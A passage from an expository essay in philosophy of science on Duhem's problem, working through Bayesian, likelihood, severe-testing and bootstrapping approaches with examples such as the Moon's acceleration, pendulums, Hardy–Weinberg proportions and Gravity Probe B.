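| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

If something unknown is changing the Earth's rotation, it could shift the Moon's apparent motion in either direction and by any amount. Dorling put the chance that the shift would be in the right direction and within 10 percent of the right size at 1 in 20. If the rotation is steady and Newton's theory is false, a rival theory must account for the extra acceleration. Dorling thought the rivals that could produce an effect of about the right size deserved at most a fiftieth of the probability a scientist of the time would have given to all rivals together. He gave those rivals a 1 in 20 chance of matching the figure, so the overall probability is 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.001.

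The products add up to 0.02006. The posterior probability of Newton's theory is therefore 0.018 / 0.02006, or about 0.90, almost the same as before the failed prediction. The posterior probability of the auxiliary A is 0.00006 / 0.02006, or about 0.003, so A goes from slightly more likely than not to almost certainly false.

The same calculation explains why Laplace's apparent success impressed people much more than Adams's correction worried them. If Newton's theory and a steady rotation had entailed the observed figure, as Laplace thought, the first row of the table would have a likelihood of 1 instead of 0, and the probability of Newton's theory would have risen from 0.9 to 0.996. The success would have raised the odds on the theory from 9:1 to about 270:1, while the failure lowered them only to about 8.7:1.

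The verdict on the auxiliary was also right. Tides slow the Earth's rotation, though Morrison, an astronomer at the Royal Greenwich Observatory, concluded in 1971 that they do not fully account for the measured slowing. His conclusion does not undermine the verdict, because A covered every influence on the rotation, not only the tides.

### Which inputs matter

When Dorling first published the example, he thought the result depended on the precision of the observation and on Newton's theory starting out more probable than the auxiliary. He later found that neither was essential. The 1 in 20 for precision multiplies every likelihood except the zero, so it cancels out. The priors matter somewhat, but the 1 in 50 matters more. The second and third rows below are his variations, and the last two come from changing a single likelihood.

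| Change to the inputs | Newton's theory afterwards | Steady rotation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Prior of A is 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| Prior of H is 0.6 and of A is 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| Likelihood is 0.05 if only A is true | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood is 1 if only A is true | 0.225 | 0.75 |

Even an auxiliary that starts out much more probable than the theory can take most of the blame, as the second and third rows show. Newton's theory is protected because its rivals could not explain the Moon's motion any better. Laws of force that depend only on distance work the same way forwards and backwards in time, so they should not make the Moon speed up indefinitely. Some theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed would make the Moon speed up, but Laplace had shown that the effect would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light.

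In the last row, the only serious rival to Newton's theory predicts exactly what astronomers saw, so the blame moves to Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit was roughly such a case after 1915, because Einstein's theory predicted the observed drift without an unseen planet.

Dorling thinks this explains why theories in physics can often survive failures that would badly damage a theory in the social sciences. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. Marxists could blame an auxiliary, such as the assumption that workers had little power. But most rival theories led people to expect rising living standards, so the result strongly favoured the rivals.

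A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. In 1915 Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If it does, magnetising an iron rod should make the rod turn slightly. Careful measurements showed that the rod turned, but only half as much as predicted, and nobody could find a plausible disturbance to explain the difference. Suppose the odds against an unknown disturbance were 1,000 to 1, and that such a disturbance would make the observed turning almost certain if the theory were true. Suppose also that the chance of this result was only 1 in 10,000 if the theory were false. The result then multiplies the odds on the theory by about ten.

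According to Dorling, physicists accepted the result as support for the theory. They later explained the factor of two by the electron's spin, which produces most of the magnetism in iron. The theory was therefore right that magnetism involves rotation inside matter, but largely wrong about what was rotating.

### Counting only the refutation

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Strevens proposed a different calculation. He noted that a result can change the probability of H other than by refuting H and A together. He argued that Duhem's problem concerns only the effect of the refutation, so a calculation that includes other effects, as Dorling's does, avoids the problem instead of solving it.

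To isolate that effect, suppose that all we learn is that H and A are not both true. If H is still true, then A must be false, and the prior probability of this combination is P(H) − P(H and A). The cases that remain possible have a total probability of 1 − P(H and A). Therefore:

P(H | not both H and A) = [P(H) − P(H and A)] / [1 − P(H and A)]

With the same priors for the Moon, the probability of Newton's theory becomes (0.9 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78. The probability of a steady rotation becomes (0.6 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.13.

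These are the figures in the fourth row of the table above, where the result was equally probable in all three remaining cases and so could not favour any of them. We can therefore split Dorling's calculation into two steps. Learning that H and A are not both true lowers the probability of the theory from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.13. Learning the Moon's actual motion then raises the theory's probability to 0.90 and lowers the auxiliary's to 0.003, because the result was very improbable if only the auxiliary was true.

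With other priors the two methods can disagree about what to blame. If Newton's theory has a prior of 0.9 and the assumption that the Earth rotates steadily has a prior of 0.99, Strevens's formula gives posteriors of 0.08 for the theory and 0.91 for steady rotation. Dorling's likelihoods give 0.75 for the theory and 0.165 for steady rotation. On Strevens's formula, whichever assumption was less probable before the failed prediction is still less probable after it. He therefore advises scientists to test a hypothesis using auxiliaries that are as well established as possible, so that a failed prediction counts strongly against the hypothesis. This is good advice when the result has no bearing on the two assumptions beyond showing that they aren't both true. But if astronomers had been very confident that the Earth's rotation was steady, it would have led them to blame the wrong assumption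 for the failed prediction about the Moon.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the formula seldom applies. It gives the correct posterior for H only if the result is as probable when H is true and A is false as it is, on average, across all cases in which H and A are not both true. Dietrich and Honenberger repeat Fitelson and Waterman's lottery example. H is the hypothesis that the winning number is 1 to 5 or 11, A is the assumption that it is 4 to 9, and the evidence is that it is 1 to 3 or 6 to 9.

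H and A are each true for six of the lottery's twelve tickets, so each starts with a probability of 0.5. Both are true only for tickets 4 and 5, and the evidence excludes these two and three others. Strevens's formula lowers each probability to 0.4. But H is true for three of the seven remaining tickets and A for the other four, so the correct probabilities are 0.43 for H and 0.57 for A. The evidence has made A more probable, even though it refuted the combination of H and A.

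Strevens replied that he meant the formula to give only the effect of refuting the combination, not the total effect of the evidence. On that reading the lottery is not a counterexample, since the rest of the evidence accounts for the difference. But a scientist who has to decide what to believe needs the total effect. Fitelson and Waterman preferred Dorling's method for this reason, and the Moon example supports their choice, because the information that Strevens sets aside made astronomers so confident that the Earth's rotation was to blame. His formula is more useful as a starting point for someone who cannot yet say how well each remaining possibility explains the result.

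Dorling's method has a related limitation, which is that it assumes the theory and the auxiliary are independent. This is reasonable for Newton's laws and tidal friction, but Strevens pointed out that a theory is often not independent of assumptions about the equipment used to test it. Scientists then have to estimate the probability of each combination directly instead of multiplying two priors.

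### Whether the numbers are fitted to the verdict

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who made Dorling's example well known, held that Bayes' theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, disputes this in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). She thinks scientists should judge a claim by how severely they have tested it, not by how strongly they believe it.

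Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, compares Dorling's calculation to a homework problem in which the student knows which assumption scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that produce this answer. Exchanging the numbers for H and A would reverse the verdict, giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.003 and a steady rotation 0.90, and Bayes' theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of numbers over the other.

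Dorling answers that he estimated the numbers from what scientists of the time wrote, rather than choosing them freely, and that a wide range of estimates led to the same conclusion. The 1 in 50 figure also has a physical justification, because most known rivals to Newton's theory could not make the Moon speed up by the right amount. Nobody has offered a similar reason for exchanging the numbers.

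Mayo accepts that the probabilities may describe what astronomers believed, but doubts that they justified blaming the Earth's rotation. She objects, among other things, that a prior of 0.9 leaves too little room for theories nobody has thought of yet. This matters little, because if Newton's theory starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.49 and the auxiliary still falls to about 0.015. Unknown theories are a bigger problem for the estimate that 1 in 50 rivals would explain the Moon's motion, since it is hard to say how many of them would. But even if a fifth of the rivals could explain it, Newton's theory would fall only from 0.9 to 0.87, and the auxiliary would end at 0.03.

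Another complaint is that the method is hard to apply to evidence scientists already have. Astronomers had known about the Moon's acceleration long before Adams corrected Laplace, so in 1853 they would have given it a probability of practically 1. To use Dorling's likelihoods, they would have to imagine how strongly they would have expected the acceleration if they had not known about it. Mayo doubts that anyone can do this reliably, or that the answer matters once the result is known. Bayesians disagree about how to handle the difficulty. Still, scientists routinely compare how well different theories would have predicted a known fact, as physicists did when they credited Einstein with explaining Mercury's orbit.

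Her most effective example is the British physicist Oliver Lodge, who resisted Einstein's explanation of the 1919 eclipse results. Lodge was a spiritualist who hoped to reach his dead son, Raymond, through the ether. If he was sure enough of Newton's physics, he could use Bayes' theorem to conclude that something other than the Sun's gravity had produced the extra bending of light. His colleagues asked whether each proposed cause could have bent the light by the observed amount, and did not treat his confidence as evidence.

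A Bayesian can point out that the eclipse case differs from that of the Moon's acceleration because Einstein's theory had predicted the result. Suppose Lodge gave a probability of 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that nothing else bent the light, and thought that if something else did, it had a 1 in 20 chance of bending it by the observed amount. If he began with a probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.1 for Einstein's, the result would lower Newton's to 0.225. To keep it at 0.97, he would have had to start at 0.999. That seems far too confident for someone who knew about Mercury. But Bayes' theorem does not rule out such a prior, so Bayesians have to criticise it on other grounds, such as the evidence that Lodge already had.

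Mayo is therefore right that a Bayesian calculation can't show which assumption is false if its inputs are only somebody's opinions. It can show what those opinions imply, and which of them a critic would have to change to reach a different verdict. In Dorling's example, the calculation points to how well rival theories could explain the Moon's motion, which astronomers could discuss even if they disagreed about how probable Newton's theory was.

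The calculation also divides the blame only among the assumptions that someone has listed. Several astronomers at first thought that Adams had made a mathematical error, a possibility that Dorling's four cases leave out. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2011), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi describe a similar difficulty in their own field, using the example of a model of how income affected voting in American states. The model allowed some states to be more Republican than others, but assumed that the difference between rich and poor voters was the same everywhere.

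When Gelman and his colleagues plotted the model's results beside the survey data, they saw that this assumption was wrong. The gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. They had not calculated the probability that the model was true, and doing so would not have told them what to change. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that Bayesian statisticians need to check their models against data as well as calculate posterior probabilities. A Bayesian can add a possible fault to the list and recalculate, but only after someone has noticed it by some means other than the theorem.

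### Comparing likelihoods without priors

Sober thinks that Bayesians often can't give their probabilities an objective meaning. For example, nobody can say how probable each alternative to Newton's theory would be if the theory were false, so nobody can calculate how probable the observed orbit of Uranus would be in that case. Treating these probabilities as personal opinions does not help, because other people would have no reason to accept the conclusion. He therefore uses only likelihoods in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another, on his account, if the first makes the evidence more probable than the second does, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

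He returns to the tuberculosis test, but now supposes that the doctor does not know which of two companies made the test kit. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. A man called Newman tests positive. The probability of this result is:

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not | 0.002 | 0.005 |

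Whichever kit the doctor used, the positive result strongly favours tuberculosis, by about 500 to 1 for the Madison kit and 198 to 1 for the Middleton kit. But it does not show which kit the doctor used, because it very slightly favours the Madison kit if Newman has the disease and favours the Middleton kit by 5 to 2 if he does not. The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis but does not clearly support or undermine the auxiliary assumption about the kit, even though the probability of a positive result depends on both.

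Usually doctors know which kit they are using but are less sure of its exact error rates. One more result hardly changes the estimates of those rates, because the company has already tested so many people. If Newman has tuberculosis, the estimated chance that the Madison kit detects the disease rises from 997 in 1,000 to 998 in 1,001. If the company had tested only two people in each group, we would have learned much more about the kit from Newman's result.

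Sober concludes that holism is false if it means that evidence can never affect H and A differently. His example shows this, though Duhem did not deny that physicists could have good reasons to blame one assumption before another. The example also depends on knowing which of the 2,000 people had tuberculosis, which doctors needed other tests and assumptions to find out.

Likelihoods sometimes cannot divide the blame. If someone measures a large triangle and its angles add up to more than 180 degrees, space may be curved, or it may be flat and contain one of Reichenbach's universal forces. The two explanations can make the measurement equally probable, and more probable than it would be if space were flat and had no such forces. The measurement is then evidence against the combination of flat space and no universal forces, but it doesn't show which of those two assumptions to give up. Sober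 thinks such cases are exceptional in science.

Likelihoods are also hard to use when a hypothesis leaves some numbers open. "Pressure rises in a straight line with temperature" does not give any reading a definite probability until someone chooses a particular line. Statisticians often handle this by fitting each model to the data, then penalising it for the number of values they had to adjust. One common score, which the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced, is

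AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable values and L is the highest likelihood that the model can reach by adjusting them. A lower score means that the model should predict new data better. The penalty is necessary because a model with many adjustable values can fit accidental features of the old data that will not recur.

Biologists face a version of Duhem's problem when they use DNA to work out whether chimpanzees are more closely related to humans or to gorillas. To get predictions about DNA from a family tree, they also need a model of how DNA changes. The simplest model treats every change from one chemical letter to another as equally likely, while a more complicated one allows the rates to differ. Suppose that lower scores are better, and that the tree pairing humans with chimpanzees scores 1,010 with the simple model and 1,012 with the complicated one, while the tree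 pairing chimpanzees with gorillas scores 1,030 and 1,027 respectively. The first tree is better with either model, but the scores don't clearly favour one model over the other.

Dietrich and Honenberger object that Sober's method works only if the alternatives cover every possibility, as having and not having tuberculosis do. That seems too strict, since the two kits are not the only possible ones, and biologists can compare two family trees without scoring every other tree. The real limitation is that someone has to propose definite alternatives. Adams and Le Verrier compared Newton's theory with seven planets to Newton's theory with eight, without constructing another law of gravity. Likelihoods could help them choose between those two combinations, but could not show whether a law neither had considered would do better. Sober accepts this, since he does not think a solution to Duhem's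 problem has to tell scientists which alternatives to invent.

### Logic and further information

Dorling, Strevens, Mayo and Sober disagree partly because they use different information. Dietrich and Honenberger distinguish a logical form of Duhem's problem from an epistemic one. In the logical form, we know only that the prediction failed, so no method can justify blaming either H or A more than the other. In the epistemic form, we also know something about H, A or the result, such as how well a test kit has worked before, and this can justify blaming one more than the other.

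By this standard, even Strevens's formula addresses the epistemic form, because it needs prior probabilities. Dietrich and Honenberger think he was wrong to exclude so much other information, since scientists normally have it and ought to use it. They consider Bayesian methods logically sound but think it is hard to find well-founded numbers to put into them. They see more promise in the approaches of Mayo and Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology. Darden treats a failed prediction as a doctor treats symptoms, looking for the part of the theory that could have caused it.

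One of Darden's examples is a 1905 experiment in which the French biologist Lucien Cuénot bred yellow mice that each carried one gene for yellow fur and one for another colour. Yellow was dominant, so there should have been three yellow young for every one of another colour, but he found about 2.55. He also found no yellow mice that had inherited the yellow gene from both parents.

Cuénot suggested that sperm and eggs carrying the yellow gene do not combine with each other. The American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan suggested that the sperm and eggs were not pure, and that each carried a hidden gene for another colour. William Castle and Clarence Little blamed the unstated assumption that all the embryos were equally likely to survive. If embryos with two yellow genes die, a quarter of the young are missing, and the expected ratio among the rest is 2 to 1. The litters should also be smaller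 than usual, as Cuénot's were.

The missing type of mouse and the small litters helped to choose between these explanations, whereas the failure of the 3 to 1 prediction alone did not favour any of them. If yellow eggs merely avoided yellow sperm and combined with others, there would be no obvious reason for smaller litters. Bayesians could include this evidence about how the prediction failed by comparing the likelihood of small litters on each explanation, so the case does not require a choice between Darden's approach and theirs.

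### How strong beliefs survive

In *How to never be wrong* (2019), the psychologist Samuel Gershman argues that blaming an auxiliary may sometimes be reasonable for people in general, as it can be for astronomers. He shows that a learner who follows Bayes' theorem can keep a belief despite evidence against it, if the belief starts out strong and there is an auxiliary available to blame. People often keep beliefs in this way, and psychologists commonly attribute it to wishful thinking or mental shortcuts.

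Gershman applies this to stereotypes, religious belief and conspiracy theories, among other things. Someone who holds a stereotype and meets a person who does not fit it may decide that this person is a special case. He also discusses animals that have learned to expect a shock after a sound. If the shocks suddenly stop, an animal may infer that it is in a new situation and keep its old expectation for the original one. This would explain why its fear of the sound often returns later.

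This argument shows that a stubborn belief is not by itself proof of irrationality, but not that people who protect their beliefs usually reason well. They may have given the belief too high a prior, or thought of an excuse only because they wanted one. To tell the difference, psychologists need to know what people believed before they saw the evidence.

Repeated failures should also lower confidence in even a strong belief. Suppose someone gives a belief a probability of 0.95, and each prediction depends on a new auxiliary with an even chance of being true. If each failure shows only that the belief and the auxiliary are not both true, it multiplies the odds on the belief by the probability that the auxiliary was false, here one half. The belief's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90 after one failure and to 0.37 after five. If the person had instead given each auxiliary only a 10 percent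 chance of being true, the belief's probability would still be 0.92 after five failures, but the person should then have expected the predictions to fail from the start.

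## Whether auxiliaries must be true, and how they are checked separately

A calculation like Dorling's gives every auxiliary some probability of being true. But scientists often use auxiliaries they know to be false, as Millikan did when he treated air as continuous. A strict Bayesian would have to give such an assumption a probability of zero. The combination of H and A would then have a probability of zero before the experiment, so refuting it could not change the probability of H. This wrongly implies that idealised equations are useless for testing anything.

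In *How to do things with theory*, the philosopher Corey Dethier concludes that auxiliaries mostly work as tools rather than as premises. Unlike a premise, which has to be true for an argument to succeed, a tool only has to be reliable, meaning that it usually gives the right answer to a particular question in particular conditions. A thermometer that would melt on the Sun can still show whether it is freezing outside. In *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, Dethier argues that Duhem confused the assumptions needed to derive a prediction with those that make the result evidence. If that is right, Cartwright's argument theory is also too strict, because it counts a fact as evidence only if every premise in the argument is true.

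### A pendulum and a population

One of Dethier's examples comes from a dispute between Newton and Huygens. Newton held that every piece of matter attracts every other. Huygens accepted a force that keeps the planets in their orbits, but not a universal attraction. Both expected gravity to be weaker at the equator, where the Earth's rotation partly offsets it, but they disagreed about how much weaker. Travellers could check by timing pendulums. If a pendulum of length *l* takes a time T to swing there and back, then

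a = 4π²l/T²

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity.

A pendulum that takes one second to swing in each direction is about 994 millimetres long. Newton calculated that it should be about 4.3 millimetres shorter at the equator than at the poles, and Huygens calculated about 3.4. But the usual formula relating a pendulum's length to its period is false, because it ignores the fact that a wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one. A pendulum that swings 5° to each side must be about 0.9 millimetres shorter to keep the same time, and this error is as large as the difference between the two predictions. At 1° the error is only 0.04 millimetres, so Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small.

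The early measurements varied too much to settle the dispute. The modern figure is about 5.3 millimetres, more than either man predicted. Newton's prediction was too low because he had assumed that the Earth is equally dense throughout, which was another false auxiliary. The error in the pendulum formula mattered much less, because if travellers use equally wide swings in both places, it shortens both pendulums in the same proportion and the comparison between them is still correct.

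Dethier's other example is from genetics. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and S, with frequencies p and q. In the next generation, the proportions of people with two copies of A, one of each, and two copies of S should be

p², 2pq and q²

The Hardy–Weinberg model gives genotype proportions that hold exactly only in an infinitely large population with random mating, no mutation, no migration and no differences in survival. Biologists use it to look for heterozygote advantage, in which people with one copy of each version of a gene survive better than others. Such an advantage is a difference in survival, so the model is false whenever the effect is real. Dethier compares the model to a control group because it gives the proportions to expect if there were no effect.

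The S version might be the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, then 1,000 newborns should include 810 people with two copies of A, 180 with one of each and 10 with two copies of S. Suppose malaria kills a fifth of the 810, all of the 180 survive and none of the 10 do. Of the 828 adults, 180 have one copy of each version, but the Hardy–Weinberg proportions calculated from the adults' own gene frequencies would give only about 160.

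Dethier treats an excess like this as a sign of heterozygote advantage, but it could have another cause. If malaria killed nobody and only the 10 people with two copies of S died, there would still be 180 adults with one copy of each version, while the model predicts 164. So the model can reliably show whether something has disturbed the proportions, but not whether people with one copy of each version are the fittest. To find that out, biologists would also have to compare their survival with that of people who have two copies of A. The philosopher Wendy Parker's standard for models is "adequacy for purpose", which a model may meet for one question but not for a closely related one.

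### Whether reliability brings the problem back

A defender of Duhem can reply that neither test needs a false premise. The physicist needs only the true claim that the pendulum formula is accurate to within 0.04 millimetres for swings of up to 1°. The biologist needs only the theorem that the proportions would be p², 2pq and q² if nothing disturbed them.

This reply seems correct, but anyone who makes it accepts much of Dethier's position, because the new claims are more modest than the old ones and easier to check. Showing that the formula works for small swings on Earth doesn't require a theory of pendulums on the Moon. Dethier compares this with a person who has seen only white swans. That person has good reason to expect the next swan on the local pond to be white, but much less reason to think that all swans are white.

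Scientists still have to assume that the tool is reliable here, and that assumption can be false. A prediction may fail because a tool was unreliable rather than because the hypothesis was false, so Duhem's logical point holds. Dethier accepts that every test is also a test of the tools, but argues that how well scientists can separate the tools from the hypothesis varies from case to case. They can do it easily if they can use the same tool on a similar problem whose answer they know, or a different tool on the same problem. If they can do neither, they may have to judge a large group of assumptions together.

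Dethier also shows how reliability affects the probability of a hypothesis. Let *h* be the hypothesis that it is freezing outside, *d* a thermometer reading below freezing, and *r* the claim that the thermometer is working. If a broken thermometer's readings are worthless, then

P(h | d) = P(r) × P(h | d and r) + P(not r) × P(h)

Suppose the prior probability of frost is 0.5 and a reading from a working thermometer would raise it to 0.99. The reading raises the probability to 0.94 if the thermometer has a 90 percent chance of working, but only to 0.79 if that chance is 60 percent. The same formula applies to an idealised model, because *r* is the claim that the model is reliable, which can be probable even though the model is false.

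The formula assumes that the reading gives no information about whether the thermometer works, which is often false. Suppose the same reading occurs in July, when the chance of frost is 1 in 1,000. A working thermometer shows a reading below freezing only if there is frost, while a broken one does so half the time. The formula gives a probability of frost of about 0.90. But if the observer also uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the thermometer works, that probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.02, and the probability of frost is also only about 0.02. An unexpected result counts against the tool as well as for the hypothesis, so scientists need evidence of the tool's reliability from another source.

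### When several models agree

One possible source of confidence is agreement with other models, which philosophers call robustness. In the example of the DNA family trees, the tree that pairs humans with chimpanzees scored better under both models of how DNA changes, so the biologists would not need to know which model was right to prefer that tree.

Many philosophers doubt that such agreement provides much evidence. Rival models usually contradict one another, so at most one can be true. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, whom Dethier cites, point out that if agreement helps only by making it likely that one of the models is true, it does not help when scientists know that all of them are false.

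The objection is much weaker if the models only have to be reliable rather than true. Suppose that three models each have an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their errors are independent. If all three give the answer yes, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that yes is correct are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. But if a shared flaw makes all three wrong in the same cases, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for a single model. Common models of DNA change, for example, treat each position in the DNA as changing independently of its neighbours, so agreement among them cannot reveal an error in that assumption.

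### Calibration, controls and bootstrapping

To calibrate an instrument, scientists use it to measure something whose value they already know. A thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high is usable once its owner has found the error by testing it in melting ice. But calibration in one range does not guarantee accuracy in another. Mercury and water thermometers, for example, can agree at 0 and 100 °C and still differ widely in between.

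Scientists can allow for a disturbance without knowing its size by using a control group, as in the randomised trials that Cartwright discusses. This works only if the disturbance affects both groups alike. If the treated patients also get better nursing, the measured effect of the medicine will include the effect of the nursing.

Clark Glymour proposed a more general method in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) as an alternative to the view that a successful prediction supports whatever entails it. Suppose that H and its auxiliaries entail O, and O occurs. If we add an irrelevant claim, such as "Shakespeare was left-handed", the combination still entails O, so on that view O supports the whole combination. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjuncts. It matters for Duhem's problem because an account of testing that allows such additions cannot show which parts of a theory the evidence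 supports.

Glymour's method, which he called bootstrapping, requires scientists to use their observations to calculate a value for every quantity in the hypothesis. They may use other parts of the theory, and even the hypothesis itself, as long as different observations could have contradicted the hypothesis. For example, a scientist might test the law PV = kT on a sample of gas without knowing the constant *k*. If the pressure is 100 kilopascals, the volume 25 litres and the temperature 300 kelvin, then *k* is 8.33. At 360 kelvin and the same volume, the pressure should be 120 kilopascals. A reading of 130 would contradict the law, so this is a real test even though the scientist used the law to find *k*. These readings give no value for Shakespeare's handedness, so the test does not support any claim about it.

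Newton's argument for gravity similarly used his second law to turn accelerations into forces, which he could then compare with the law of gravity. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, and it accelerates towards the Earth at 0.0027 metres per second squared, about 1/3,600 of the acceleration of a falling stone, as an inverse-square law requires. An error in the second law could in principle hide an error in the law of gravity. Glymour therefore advised scientists to test each hypothesis in several ways, using different auxiliaries, because errors are unlikely to cancel every time.

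David Christensen and other critics constructed cases in which irrelevant claims still passed Glymour's test, and Glymour revised his conditions in response. Bayesians have a simpler answer to the Shakespeare example. The success of O raises the probability of H, and so of "H, and Shakespeare was left-handed", but it leaves the probability that Shakespeare was left-handed unchanged.

Glymour asks whether a test could have gone against the hypothesis, while Mayo, who criticised the Bayesians' use of prior probabilities, asks how likely the test was to go against the hypothesis if the hypothesis was false. In her terms, a claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had the claim been false.

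In one of her examples, a traveller weighs herself before and after a trip. Suppose each weighing has a standard error of 0.2 kilograms, and the scales show a gain of 0.1 kilograms. If she had really gained a kilogram, the scales would have shown a larger increase more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the claim "she gained less than a kilogram" has passed a severe test. If she had really gained 0.2 kilograms, the scales would have shown a larger increase only about 64 percent of the time, so the claim "she gained less than 0.2 kilograms" has not passed a severe test, even though it fits the reading.

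The traveller can test her scales separately by weighing an object of known weight. If several scales give the correct weight, anyone who blames them for her result has to suppose that they go wrong only when she stands on them. That is logically possible but no longer a serious reason to doubt the result.

### Gravity Probe B

Gravity Probe B, a satellite that NASA launched in April 2004, shows how far scientists can take this kind of checking. General relativity predicts that the axis of a spinning gyroscope in orbit will drift for two reasons. The Earth's mass curves spacetime, which causes the geodetic effect, and the Earth's rotation pulls spacetime round slightly, which causes frame-dragging. In the satellite's polar orbit, the two drifts are at right angles, so scientists can measure them separately. Everitt, DeBra and colleagues (2011), in *Gravity Probe B*, reported these results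 from four gyroscopes, in thousandths of an arcsecond a year, with minus signs showing the direction of drift.

| | Geodetic effect | Frame-dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −6,606.1 | −39.2 |
| Gyroscope 1 | −6,588.6 ± 31.7 | −41.3 ± 24.6 |
| Gyroscope 2 | −6,707.0 ± 64.1 | −16.1 ± 29.7 |
| Gyroscope 3 | −6,610.5 ± 43.2 | −25.0 ± 12.1 |
| Gyroscope 4 | −6,588.7 ± 33.2 | −49.3 ± 11.4 |
| Combined | −6,601.8 ± 18.3 | −37.2 ± 7.2 |

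Adler (2014), in *The three-fold theoretical basis of the Gravity Probe B gyro precession calculation*, separates the theory behind the predictions into three parts. The first is that gravity is a matter of the geometry of spacetime, the second is that a formula Josef Lense and Hans Thirring published in 1918 describes the spacetime around the spinning Earth, and the third is that a gyroscope's axis follows a particular rule as it moves through curved spacetime. Earlier evidence supported each part. For example, experimenters had shown that different materials fall at the same rate to better than one part in a trillion, as one would expect if gravity is geometrical. Adler says that a failed prediction would have caused a "major theoretical quandary" because physicists had good reasons to trust every part.

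Physicists would also have had to consider the apparatus. The gyroscopes were quartz spheres 38 millimetres across, with a thin superconducting coating, and a telescope compared their axes with the direction of the star IM Pegasi. Before launch, the team listed 133 possible disturbances and calculated that all were negligible. They also had to allow for the star's own motion across the sky, which was 20 thousandths of an arcsecond a year in the frame-dragging direction, about half the effect they wanted to measure.

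The list turned out to be inadequate. Near the end of the mission, the team deliberately pointed the satellite at other stars to see how the gyroscopes would respond, and found that a torque (a twisting force) pushed their axes sideways. Everitt and colleagues (2011) put the torque at 200 to 500 times the predicted size. *The Gravity Probe B test of general relativity* (Everitt, Muhlfelder and colleagues, 2015) puts it at about 1,000 times. By the 2015 paper's figures, a gyroscope 20 arcseconds out of line with the satellite would drift by about 6 thousandths of an arcsecond a day, so in a week it would drift as far as frame-dragging should move it in a year. Misalignments of that size were routine, because the Earth's motion round the Sun shifts the star's apparent position by up to 20 arcseconds.

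Two other problems surprised the team. Each gyroscope's slow wobble changed over time, which made its readings harder to calibrate. The axes also sometimes jumped by as much as 0.1 arcseconds within a day or two. The team traced all three problems to patches of electric charge on the housings and on the gyroscopes themselves, which were almost perfectly round but electrically uneven.

To allow for the torques, the team added them to the equations for the drift:

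- north–south drift = r_NS + kμ_WE + jumps
- west–east drift = r_WE − kμ_NS + jumps

Here r_NS and r_WE are the steady drifts that relativity predicts, μ_NS and μ_WE are the gyroscope's misalignments with the satellite in each direction, and *k* is the strength of the torque. The torque pushes the axis at right angles to the misalignment, and the direction of the misalignment changed through the year, so the team could distinguish the torque's effect from a steady drift. By luck, the coatings had trapped a little magnetism as they cooled, and the team used its pattern to work out exactly how each sphere was turning, which they needed to know to calculate the jumps.

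Because the full model had 1,227 adjustable values, it might have fitted almost anything. The team had millions of readings from each gyroscope to limit this risk, and they could also check the model in other ways. Under the model, the axis should follow a particular spiral during a jump, and the observed path matched it closely. The torque's strength in the tests near the end agreed with its strength in the main data. After the launch, laboratory measurements on a similar sphere found patches up to several centimetres across, whereas earlier microscope images had suggested patches no larger than a thousandth of a millimetre.

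The team also analysed some of the data without modelling the sideways torque, using only the drift in the direction of the misalignment. This gave −6,676 ± 31 for the geodetic effect and −48 ± 26 for frame-dragging. The geodetic figure is a little over two standard errors from the prediction, and the frame-dragging figure is too imprecise to establish the effect by itself.

The evidence for the geodetic effect depends much less on the model of the patches, because the drift was visible in the readings of all four gyroscopes before anyone corrected for the torques. The frame-dragging result needed those corrections. If the corrections are right, the combined figure is about five standard errors from zero, so the claim that frame-dragging exists has passed a severe test. The result is not a severe test of the exact size predicted, since an effect 20 percent smaller would also fit. Will (2011),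 in *Finally, results from Gravity Probe B*, notes that the original aim was an accuracy of 1 percent, and that the many adjustable values account for most of the final uncertainty of about 20 percent.

The team developed the model after seeing the data, and they knew what Einstein's theory predicted. Evans (2016), in *The Generation of Knowledge through Experimentation in Fundamental Physics*, examines the analysis using Mayo's idea of severity. Despite many worries, he concludes that the team's claims are valid. In his view, scientists may use the same data to build a model and to test a hypothesis, as long as the test is severe.

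Two other satellites, LAGEOS and LAGEOS 2, provide a more independent check. They carry no gyroscopes. Researchers tracked them with lasers and found that frame-dragging was slowly turning their orbits, with a stated uncertainty of about 10 percent. The main risk in this measurement is an error in the model of the Earth's uneven gravity, which is unrelated to electric patches. Agreement between the two experiments is therefore better evidence than agreement among four gyroscopes whose readings all went through the same analysis.

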